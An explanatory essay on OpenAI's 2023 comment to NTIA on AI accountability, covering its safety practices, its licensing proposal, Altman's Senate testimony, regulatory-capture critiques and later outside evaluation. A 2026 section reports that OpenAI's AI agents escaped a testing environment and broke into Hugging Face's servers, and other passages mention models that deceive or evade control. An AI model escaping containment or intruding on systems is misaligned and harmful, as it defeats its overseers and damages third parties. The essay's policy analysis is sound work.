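# OpenAI's 2023 comment to NTIA on AI accountability

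## What NTIA asked and how OpenAI described its own safety practices

On June 12, 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, submitted its roughly 2,000-word *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications and information policy. The filing responded to a request for comment, a public notice in which an agency invites anyone to answer its questions in writing before it reports or acts. Most of the filing describes OpenAI's own approach to safety. At the end, OpenAI also backed registration (a duty to tell the government about the training of a model) and licensing (a duty to get permission, possibly with conditions, before building or releasing one) for future generations of the most capable models.

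Critics have called licensing a way to protect OpenAI from its competitors. This is known as regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the firms it should control. How valid this criticism is depends partly on what OpenAI was already doing without being legally required to, and on how much outside checking it was willing to accept.

### What NTIA wanted to know

NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) on April 13, 2023, and accepted public comments until June 12. The notice centers on two terms, accountability and assurance. NTIA considers a company accountable only when someone holds it responsible for its decisions. Assurance supports accountability by giving people outside the company reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy. NTIA also described two common tools, assessments and audits. An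 assessment is often a company's internal review of its own system, while an audit is often an outside review, at one point in time, against accepted benchmarks. The agency warned that people use both words loosely.

Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 written comments. The agency compared the accountability it wanted for AI to financial audits, which give outsiders a reason to trust a company's accounts. It planned to use the comments for a report with policy recommendations, but it could not impose them because, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public interest comment* noted, NTIA is not a regulatory agency. OpenAI's comment was also advice, and nothing in it bound the company.

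The notice held 34 numbered questions under six headings. NTIA asked commenters to cite the numbers they were answering, but did not require them to answer everything. OpenAI cited no numbers, so matching its text to the questions takes some judgment. This is the closest fit:

| NTIA's heading | What OpenAI addressed, at least in part | What OpenAI left out |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives (1–8) | Whether accountability tools serve outsiders or change a company's own habits (2); effects on innovation and competition (7) | Whether such tools work without legal standards (1e); trade-offs between goals such as privacy and fairness (3) |
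| Existing resources (9–14) | Tools in use today (9) | Lessons from financial and human-rights auditing (12, 13); which existing audit laws are useful (14) |
| Subjects (15–19) | Whether to examine a model or the whole system around it, and when (16); how to fit duties to risk (17) | Quality certificates (18); the government's own AI systems (19) |
| Inputs and transparency (20–23) | How to report results (23) | Which records to keep, and for how long (20); auditors' access (21); data quality (22) |
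| Barriers (24–29) | Missing standards (29) | Missing privacy law (25); contracts and trade secrets that get in the way of audits (27); cost (28) |
| Policies (30–34) | General or sector-by-sector rules (30a); harmonized requirements (34) | Which agency should enforce a law (30c); public funding (31); incentives (32) |

Most commenters probably skipped some of NTIA's questions, so OpenAI's silence on any one of them proves little. But OpenAI wrote nothing about records, auditors' access or restrictive contracts, and an outsider would need to sort out all three before checking a developer's account of itself.

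### The four practices

OpenAI first said that it expected some rules to apply across all fields and others to be specific to fields such as medicine or employment. It noted that many existing laws already cover its products, and it supported efforts to harmonize new requirements. The next part of the filing, headed "OpenAI's Current Approaches", is the longest. The last part, on "open challenges", covers tests for dangerous capabilities, independent assessments and, in four short paragraphs, registration and licensing. The whole filing is about the "highly capable foundation model", OpenAI's term for a model trained on large amounts of data that can do many tasks at or near the limit of current ability.

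OpenAI began its account of current practice with system cards, documents in which a developer reports a system's tests, risks and safeguards. It publishes one for new systems that it deploys, and by June 2023 it had published two, for the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model GPT-4. OpenAI argued that such a document should usually cover the system and not just the model, because the harm a model does also depends on who can use it, for what, and how that use is monitored. It added that writing the cards had helped shape its internal practices, and that concrete examples of a system's behavior help readers better understand the risks.

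OpenAI called it "reasonable" for outsiders to expect the kind of information in its system cards, but it did not promise to keep publishing them. The company specified no minimum contents, no deadline relative to a product's release and no outside check on accuracy.

Red teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. OpenAI does it while a model is in development, using its own staff, people who work independently of the team that built the system, and testers from outside the company. The outside testers have mostly been academic researchers and industry professionals, such as people who have worked on preventing abuse of online services. OpenAI says red teaming is valuable because it can reveal risks that nobody yet knows how to measure.

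Every step of this outside testing goes through OpenAI. The company recruits testers based on their earlier work, gives them early access, evaluates and validates their findings, and makes adjustments "where appropriate". It did not mention any right for testers to publish their findings, and it referred readers to the two system cards for an account of the work. OpenAI also did not ask the government to make external red teaming mandatory. It came closest in the licensing passage, where it wrote that license holders could have to perform risk assessments before release and that many of the practices NTIA was considering could become license conditions, but it did not say whether these would include outside testing.

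The company also runs automated evaluations, which are batches of tests that a computer can score and repeat. Its examples were tests of how readily a model produces content that is erotic, hateful or about self-harm. Staff use the scores to compare versions of a model and to help decide which one to release. OpenAI called the scores "an input into decision-making" and did not describe any score that would stop a release or any duty to publish results.

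These examples do not cover the danger behind the case for licensing, which is that some models could threaten public safety. Tests for that kind of danger appear only later in the filing, among the open challenges, where OpenAI wrote that it was "exploring and building" them. In June 2023, then, the company was proposing special rules for a class of risk it was still learning to measure, and it had no finished set of tests for a licensing agency to adopt. That could be a reason for caution about the proposal or a reason to support it.

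OpenAI's usage policies govern its customers. They forbid certain uses of its models, and its terms of use also forbid passing off a model's output as human work. OpenAI trains models to refuse some requests and uses human reviewers and automated classifiers to find violations. It may warn, then suspend, then ban users who keep breaking the rules. The rules are public, but the filing contains no figures on how often OpenAI enforces them. The policies bind users by contract, but OpenAI can rewrite them, and it told NTIA that it updates them as new risks appear.

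OpenAI noted that the law constrained it in some areas. But for all four practices, OpenAI either did the work or chose who did it, and it cited no law or contract that would require it to continue.

### Who should check the developer

A third-party assessment is an examination of a model or a company by an organization outside the developer. OpenAI wrote that independent assessments, including those by third parties, "may be increasingly valuable" as models improve. It also wrote that the process of choosing assessors with the right expertise and incentives "would benefit from further clarity", and that the standard they should apply was "an open area of exploration". Another unresolved question was how assessments should account for systems that keep changing. The company's only statement about its own plans was that it was "monitoring and considering" its approach.

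Other commenters took firmer positions. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, argued in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) that accountability measures should be mandatory and that nobody should deploy an AI system without rigorous, regular and independent testing. When NTIA asked how government might encourage companies to document their work well, EPIC's answer began, "Require it." The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, similarly wanted mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life, according to its *NTIA Request for Comment* page.

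*Comments of Consumer Reports* (Schwartz and Brookman, 2023) gave the best evidence against relying on companies' goodwill. The consumer organization argued that companies have very little incentive to volunteer for audits. Amazon and Clearview AI, two leading sellers of facial recognition, refused for years to submit their algorithms to a federal accuracy and bias test, though Clearview eventually did. Google published a voluntary civil rights audit, but civil rights advocates criticized it for its lack of detail. Consumer Reports wanted the law to require independent testing of high-risk AI. It also wanted legal powers for public-interest researchers, since professional auditors might not be disinterested either.

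Researchers proposed answers to questions that OpenAI had left open. *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023), by the cross-sector AI Policy and Governance Working Group, proposed an oversight board to judge auditors' qualifications and help settle conflicts of interest, modeled on the board that supervises financial auditors in the United States. The group also wanted the government to mandate technical access to AI systems in high-stakes areas and to scrutinize "no audit" clauses in companies' terms of use. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2023) proposed a body to set audit standards. They also wanted several kinds of examiner with different levels of access, because outsiders may notice problems that a company's chosen partners miss.

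The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) reported "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit, arguing that best practices and qualified auditors were both still scarce. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group also conceded that evaluation methods could not yet give credible assurance in many settings, especially for highly capable systems, so OpenAI's hesitation had a real basis in the state of the field. Unlike OpenAI, the Working Group treated this immaturity as a reason to build institutions, and it proposed some. OpenAI's position on audits was closer to the Chamber's, although OpenAI did not oppose a mandate outright and recommended something much more demanding than an audit for future models.

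### Voluntary commitments

OpenAI saw a role for voluntary commitments by itself and other companies before new laws took full effect. It named testing models before release, content provenance (showing where a picture, recording or text came from, especially whether an AI made it), and trust and safety (the industry's name for work against abuse of a service) as subjects for these commitments. It gave no specifics on any of them.

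On July 21, 2023, within six weeks of the June filing, the White House announced specific voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI. The companies promised internal and external red teaming before release, watermarks or other provenance tools for AI-made audio and images, and public reports on what their systems can do and where they fall short. They also promised to protect their unreleased models from theft and to share information about risks. These commitments went further than the filing in two ways. OpenAI already used external testing, but it had now committed to doing so. The public reports would also include the companies' safety evaluations and the results of their adversarial testing, which OpenAI had not promised to publish in the filing.

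The commitment covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. It included no penalty for violations and no rule for choosing the outside testers. The companies intended it to last until regulation covered the same issues.

### Outside evaluation in 2026

Outsiders now have considerably more access to OpenAI than outside testers had in 2023, largely because of an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, and they published a report in late August. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged wider access for third-party evaluators, after its rival Anthropic made a similar pledge.

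Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI first said that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later added that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

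The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three explain that she had the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI has not published the specific violations,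 so outsiders cannot determine which account is right.

METR kept its place, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, lists it with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organizations whose staff will work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a team that has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own tests catch behavior such as deception.

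The fear of narrower access looks better founded. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and many safety researchers told NPR that the pilot falls far short of it (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. The assessors still work on terms they have agreed with OpenAI. One of those terms, which would have been useful in 2023, lets Apollo Research tell the public what conditions it worked under and how those conditions limited it.

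## OpenAI's case for licensing, in the filing and before the Senate

Licensing could turn some of OpenAI's voluntary practices into legal duties. The company argued for it only briefly in the June 2023 filing, but Altman had already argued for it more strongly before a Senate subcommittee on May 16.

### Why license AI models

OpenAI began its case for licensing by arguing that the risks from highly capable foundation models grow as the models improve, particularly if a malicious person directs a model or if the model is poorly aligned with human values. Future models might therefore threaten public safety, and OpenAI believed that those that did should face requirements proportionate to the risk. It did not describe a specific threat or estimate when one might appear.

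*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published the following month by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), has more detail. They gave the examples of a model that helps a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, one that enables catastrophic cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deceiving people. They did not think any model then in use had such capabilities. Four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The paper is not company policy, since authorship did not imply an employer's endorsement, but it works through several design problems that OpenAI had left open.

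OpenAI also pointed out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. These precedents support requiring permission for dangerous work in general, but they are only loosely similar to OpenAI's proposal. A drug company needs approval before it sells a drug, whereas OpenAI wrote about a license to create a model, which a developer would need much earlier.

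Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that approval at the development stage is less common, but offered closer comparisons. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them. People who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. Their reasons for starting this early with AI were that thieves can steal a model before its release and that a developer may use a powerful model internally without ever releasing it widely.

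Finally, OpenAI argued that governments need to see what developers are training. It said disclosure could help policymakers design effective rules and anticipate trends in the most advanced AI.

### The proposal step by step

A developer would first tell the government about any training run it expected to produce a highly capable foundation model. OpenAI did not specify what the developer would have to report, when, or to which agency. It insisted that the government keep the information secure, the only feature of the design it called "crucial".

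Next, a developer would need a license to create a highly capable foundation model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". This phrase determines when the system applies, and it causes most of the difficulties.

The license would carry conditions. OpenAI's examples were a risk assessment before release, state-of-the-art security and safeguards on how people can use the model. OpenAI did not explain what finding would block a release. Anderljung and colleagues sketched an answer with four levels of risk:

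- If a model is very unlikely to pose a severe risk, it needs no extra restrictions.
- If the assessment is inconclusive, the developer monitors the model closely, perhaps for a year.
- If a model has some dangerous uses and some safe ones, the developer releases it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers.
- If the developer cannot sufficiently reduce a severe risk, it keeps the model unreleased and considers deleting it.

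OpenAI's last suggestion was to license computing providers, the companies that supply the computing power for training. It called this a "powerful complementary tool for enforcement" but did not explain how it would work. Presumably a provider would have to check that a customer held a license before selling it enough capacity for a very large training run. In OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the related suggestion that tracking computing and energy use could make international oversight of the most powerful systems workable.

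OpenAI's only firm endorsement here begins "We support the development of registration and licensing requirements" and applies to future generations of the most capable models. Even there, OpenAI did not commit to any particular requirement. The two paragraphs that describe the design use the word "could" six times, and it qualifies every step above. Congress could therefore have required a license only to release models, and not to create them, without contradicting anything OpenAI had firmly endorsed.

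### Who would need a license

To see how the trigger might work, suppose everyone agrees on a scale of capability, and Model A, which scores 100, is the most capable model that anyone has shown to be safe.

The company that built Model A plans Model B and expects it to score 120. The company needs a license before it starts training. Even in this easy case, the decision depends on a forecast, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that there was no rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities.

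A rival plans Model C and expects it to score 100. Model C would only match Model A, so on a plain reading the rival needs no license. If Model B later passes its tests, the rival can train a model that scores up to 120 without a license. Each more capable model that the leader proves safe raises this threshold for its competitors.

This may be partly intentional. Anderljung and colleagues considered a very similar trigger and saw an advantage in it, since regulators could stop covering types of model they had learned were harmless. But they also saw that it could fail if Model C used a new algorithm or better data, because Model C could then equal Model A overall and still be much better at designing pathogens. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare in detail how the two models were developed, using information that both companies would want to keep secret.

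As worded, the rule would apply first to whichever company was ahead, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture. However, OpenAI did not say who would decide that a model was safe. If a developer's own tests were enough, the leading company would help set the licensing threshold for everyone else. If only a government finding counted, there would be no threshold until the government had cleared its first model, and every developer of a highly capable model might need a license in the meantime.

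Suppose a third group plans Model D, expects it to score 95, and wants to release it as an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters so that others can run and change it. This group needs no license either. But Model A may have counted as safe only because its developer could watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once Model D's parameters are public, anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

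"Shown to be safe" could mean that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it has some and its developer controls them. Model A's record is useful evidence about Model D only in the first case. OpenAI did not say which it meant, though it argued elsewhere in the filing that a model's effects depend on the system around it. The same problem would arise if Model A itself leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

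Anderljung and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by comparing new models with those "shown not to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities". They also recommended that developers be able to withdraw a model quickly, for example by not publishing its parameters until doing so seemed safe enough. OpenAI did not mention open-weight models in the 2023 filing. NTIA asked about them separately the next year, and OpenAI (2024) submitted another comment that March.

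### What Altman told the Senate

Altman gave Congress three sets of statements about licensing. The first is his written statement for the May 16 hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which OpenAI's web page dates to June 22. The second is his spoken answers, which are in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The third is Altman's *Questions for the Record* (2023), in which he answered follow-up questions from four senators on June 22. The table compares these with the filing.

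| | Written testimony, May 16 | Spoken answers, May 16 | Filing, June 12 | Written answers, June 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | None named | Yes, to issue licenses and enforce safety standards | None named | None named |
| Trigger | A "crucial threshold of capabilities" | A capability threshold, or a compute threshold as the easier option | Likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe | Same as the filing, but how to define the models is an open question |
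| Stage covered | Development and release | Development and release | Registration of training, a license to create the model, checks before release | Checks before release; no mention of a license to create |
| Required tests | Internal and external tests before release, with published results | Specific tests that a model must pass before release | Risk assessment as a possible condition; no tests named | Same as the filing; no list of tests to pass |
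| Independent audits | External testing and "external validation mechanisms" | Mandatory | Possibly "increasingly valuable" | Not proposed |
| Power to revoke | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Small firms and open source | Not mentioned | Lighter rules below the threshold | Rules that let everyone compete fairly; open source not mentioned | How to spare smaller firms is an open question; no rule for open source |
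| International rules | Licensing "on a global scale" and possible intergovernmental oversight | US leadership, then global standards | Harmonized expectations; no global license | Same as the filing |

Altman went furthest in his spoken testimony. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked him, he agreed that AI tools should need a license, that a new agency should oversee them, and that the agency should be able to take a license away. Senator John Kennedy later asked for two or three reforms in plain English, and Altman listed a licensing agency with the power to revoke licenses first, which suggests he hadn't agreed with Graham just to be polite. He also proposed safety standards with specific tests and mandatory audits by independent experts.

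Less than four weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI left the new agency, license revocation and mandatory audits he had proposed out of its filing, even though NTIA had asked which agency should enforce an AI law. The filing went further than Altman's statements in one respect, by suggesting that computing providers be licensed.

Altman also became vaguer about the tests. At the hearing, he gave the example of checking whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", and he promised to send Kennedy more information. Kennedy then asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman replied with the GPT-4 system card and an account of OpenAI's current practice, which a licensing agency could not have turned into a pass mark. The company sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risk category.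 At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point.

The same answer may explain the filing's odd trigger. Altman wrote that a safety board at OpenAI gave extra review to models likely to be much more capable than those the company had already released, while models with technical features comparable to the released ones did not go to the board. This rule makes sense inside one company, where the old and new models have similar safeguards and the same people monitor them. It works less well for a whole industry, because a rival with an equally capable model may lack similar safeguards and monitoring.

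### Which models Altman had in mind

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what a law should cover. Altman said the easiest method would be a compute threshold, a rule that applies once a model's training uses more than a set number of computing operations. The number would have to change over time and could fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which applies once a model can do specified things. He thought this would be harder to write but more accurate.

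A compute threshold would solve part of the problem with the rival, which would need a license if Model C's training run were large enough, no matter what anyone had already shown about Model A. In the filing, OpenAI called the scale of its computing "a promising basis" for special duties on companies like itself, but it did not explain how that basis would fit with a trigger based on earlier models.

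Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold and estimated that this much computing would cost roughly $100 million or more. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and one that can afford such a run can probably afford to comply. But better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable every year. Someone could also take an open-weight model just below the threshold and train it further.

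When Ossoff pressed for examples of capabilities, Altman made clear that he was only "opining" and offered two: the ability to persuade or manipulate people, or influence their behavior or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. The first is very broad. At the same hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus cited a study in which opinionated language models changed users' views, so some models of the time might already have qualified. A workable law would need to specify a threshold for persuasion.

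Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, and not for "what these models are capable of today." He was not sure how long getting there would take. OpenAI could therefore support licensing without accepting that GPT-4, its best model at the time, should need a license.

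### Other countries and smaller developers

Altman wanted the United States to act first and then help set global standards. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He thought American influence over AI companies and the limited supply of advanced chips made the idea more practical than it sounded. In the May 22 post, OpenAI described an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict releases, and said companies could begin by adopting some of its rules voluntarily. Altman also warned the senators that badly designed rules could slow American companies while China or another country moved ahead.

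Altman repeatedly said he did not want to slow down startups, independent researchers or open-source projects. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that a rule OpenAI could handle might be too much for a smaller company. But he did not promise smaller developers a complete exemption, saying that a smaller model could still cause "great harm". The May 22 post opposed requiring licenses or audits for companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold".

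These assurances would help a small developer only while its models stayed below the licensing threshold. A startup that wanted to compete with OpenAI's best model might have to cross it, and would then face the same requirements with far less money and staff. Altman conceded in his June 22 answers that how to avoid overburdening smaller firms was still an open question. Anderljung and colleagues suggested government subsidies to help them comply. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held the licenses, and that regulators who relied on those companies' expertise could favor them.

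## The critics' case that licensing would protect OpenAI

For decades, economists have studied whether licensing in industries such as airlines and trucking favors the companies that hold the licenses. Critics of AI licensing draw heavily on that work.

### Why a company might want regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought industries ask governments for rules when they could ask for money because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it, while a rule that shuts out new companies keeps the benefit for existing ones. The federal board that regulated airlines had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates while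 the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

People now call Stigler's theory "regulatory capture", though *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, a chapter by Carrigan and Coglianese, notes that he never used the phrase. He saw limits to what an industry could get from regulation. Small companies often have more influence in politics than in the market, so when the government rationed oil imports, the smallest refiners got quotas worth 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest got 3.8 percent. A 2021 ProMarket essay adds that the theory is poor at explaining how regulation starts, because industries often oppose new rules. A company's support for a rule doesn't prove capture, but it is a reason to check who gains from the rule.

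Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added a second idea in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, and their objection serves as the public reason for the laws. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more liquor when bars are closed.

In the AI debate, OpenAI could be both a "Baptist," who supports regulation on moral grounds, and a "bootlegger," who profits from it. Gary Marcus, who raised the danger of regulatory capture at the May 2023 Senate hearing, also told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. But on Yandle's theory, sincerity matters very little, because a Sunday closing law has the same effect on bar owners no matter who asked for it.

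Critics have made three different charges against AI licensing, and each needs different evidence:

- A license makes it harder for new companies to compete.
- The agency that issues licenses comes to serve the companies that hold them.
- Talk of licensing future models draws attention away from rules for products already on sale.

Most of the best-known critics were answering Altman's testimony and not the later, vaguer filing.

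### The cost of entry

At the hearing, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, and Marcus named regulatory capture. He feared that rules would look like action but achieve little, and would burden companies so much "that only the big players can do it." He still wanted an agency, and wanted developers to make a safety case to outside reviewers before getting a license.

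The economist Joshua Gans responded to the testimony the next day by describing how licensing would protect established companies. A startup that needs a license faces delay, and it may have to meet criteria that established companies helped write. Investors will expect lower returns and fund fewer startups. A startup that succeeds anyway can apply for a license or sell itself to a company that already has one. Suppose its model would be worth $1 billion with a license, but applying costs $100 million and has a 60 percent chance of success. On its own, the startup is worth about $500 million, so a licensed company could buy it for little more than that. Gans compared this to biotechnology, where he thought drug regulation had given large pharmaceutical companies a similar advantage.

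The critics' argument is strongest if a license belongs to a company, as a banking license does. If every new model needs its own license, a company that already has one must apply again too, although its experience would help. OpenAI did not make clear in its filing which kind of license it meant.

The charge also depends on how much a license would add to the money and time needed to build a leading model. For a $100 million training run, the scale that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, a $5 million application would add only 5 percent, which probably wouldn't stop a company that had already raised the money. A six-month wait might, because its rivals could release better models in the meantime. An economist interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run can cost a billion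 dollars.

A former congressional staffer told the same researchers that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. OpenAI's proposal would have allowed this, since it could have turned existing safety practices into license conditions, and its trigger for requiring a license resembled the company's internal rule.

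OpenAI's assurances about fair competition and pressure on the leaders address the concern well for academics, hobbyists and startups that build products on someone else's model, but poorly for a company trying to overtake OpenAI. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier had benefits as well as dangers, since the government would have fewer to watch.

Licensing would therefore probably give the leaders some advantage, though how much would depend mostly on delay. Licensing could still be worthwhile. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules can improve safety on balance and still hurt competition. Large drug companies can afford the tests that regulators require far more easily than small ones can, and the 2010 financial reforms, which aimed to make banks safer, led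 many small banks to close.

### Openness and concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, worried more about power than about prices. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues and a draft of the European Union's AI Act. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer is. A regulator could therefore approve only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, and never the release of the model itself. People inside a few companies would keep full access and could use it to build the next model faster than anyone outside. Howard thought this gap could eventually make those companies more powerful than any state.

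He conceded that if AI stopped improving, licensing might cause "some regulatory capture" that society could live with. His objection is strongest if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is the case licensing is meant for.

Howard is right only if licensing would concentrate power more than the cost of training already does. It clearly would for open-weight models, since their developers cannot control what people do with them. Howard expected openness to make society safer, because many more experts could find threats and defend against them. This seems plausible for software flaws, which defenders can often fix quickly. It is less convincing for a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute. Howard's answer was to secure the equipment an attacker would need, such as DNA printers, and he admitted this would be a big job.

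### Whom the agency would serve

Senator Josh Hawley told the witnesses that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the pattern for a century. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more worried about expertise. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but unless they had money and scientists, the companies would "run circles around 'em."

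From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he responded to Altman's testimony by describing what had happened to broadcasting. The government first used licenses to prevent interference between stations and to promote competition, fairness and a variety of voices. Over time, broadcasters got many of those duties weakened or removed but kept their licenses. The licenses made them wealthy, and they used the resulting political power to protect their position.

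Wheeler's account is good evidence that license holders can wear down the conditions attached to a license, but weaker evidence that AI licenses would create monopolies. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcast license must exclude other stations. An AI license could go to every developer that met the standard, and OpenAI did not propose limiting the number.

Some features of AI make regulatory capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, concentrated resources and companies that know much more than their regulators. Officials who recognize their ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without corruption. The same paper warns that industries threatened by AI, such as law, health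 care and education, could also put pressure on an AI regulator. A captured agency might therefore work against OpenAI. Stigler found a similar pattern in state rules from the 1930s, which set stricter weight limits for trucks where they competed more directly with railroads.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the risk of capture is a reason to design an agency well. To reduce the risk, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for researchers and auditors, and stricter limits on officials who leave to work for the industry. But most of the experts they interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough, and many saw no practical way to stop officials from coming to share the industry's outlook.

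Capture does not have to be permanent either. As another ProMarket essay notes, the United States abolished much of its regulation of entry and prices in airlines and trucking in the 1970s and early 1980s. By then, the rules had already kept companies out of those industries for decades.

The reply works as a defense of licensing in general, but it is a much weaker defense of OpenAI's filing, which named no agency and so proposed no budget, staffing rules or other safeguards for one.

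### Attention to present products

Christina Montgomery of IBM answered Welch differently than Marcus had. She warned against failing to hold companies accountable for harm they were already causing, such as spreading election misinformation. IBM had its own interest in the matter, since it wanted rules for particular uses of AI and opposed a new agency. But Wheeler agreed with much of what she said. He argued that licensing the most powerful models would do nothing about the smaller open ones that people were already using to fake audio and video. He compared these to pirate radio, recalling a station the FCC found in a Brooklyn attic, made from an ordinary laptop and a cheap transmitter.

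The charge that licensing was a distraction also assumes that Congress would have done more about present products if nobody had been discussing future ones. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the Senate subcommittee's six AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses testified over 15 hours. She found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and that they presented other approaches to governing AI as unworkable or even anti-American. This shows that the industry had a large part in framing the debate, but a study of testimony cannot establish which laws Congress would otherwise have passed. Congress had failed to pass a national privacy law long before Altman asked for licenses.

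The May 2023 hearing does not fit the charge well. Senators spent most of it on elections, copyright, privacy and jobs, and Altman said this was appropriate. He supported labels for AI-generated content and a right for users to keep their data out of training. But he was much more precise about licensing than about his company's existing obligations. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's product could sue under current law, Altman said this was outside his expertise. He told Senator Dick Durbin that he didn't yet know the right answer on liability.

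The Baptists' reply is that a company with something to gain can still be right about the danger. Wheeler called the catastrophe that Altman seemed to have in mind "hypothetical". But Altman had warned the senators about models that escape, and OpenAI's own agents did so in the incident it revealed in July 2026. The escape was not a catastrophe, but it makes the warning hard to dismiss as a distraction. It does not show that a license would have prevented the incident, or that Congress had to choose between future and present risks.

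### Lawsuits, or standards without licenses

Hawley proposed instead that Congress create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company behind it, including through class actions. This would not require an agency that companies could capture, and startups would not need permission before beginning work. Gans similarly preferred registration followed by liability for actual harm.

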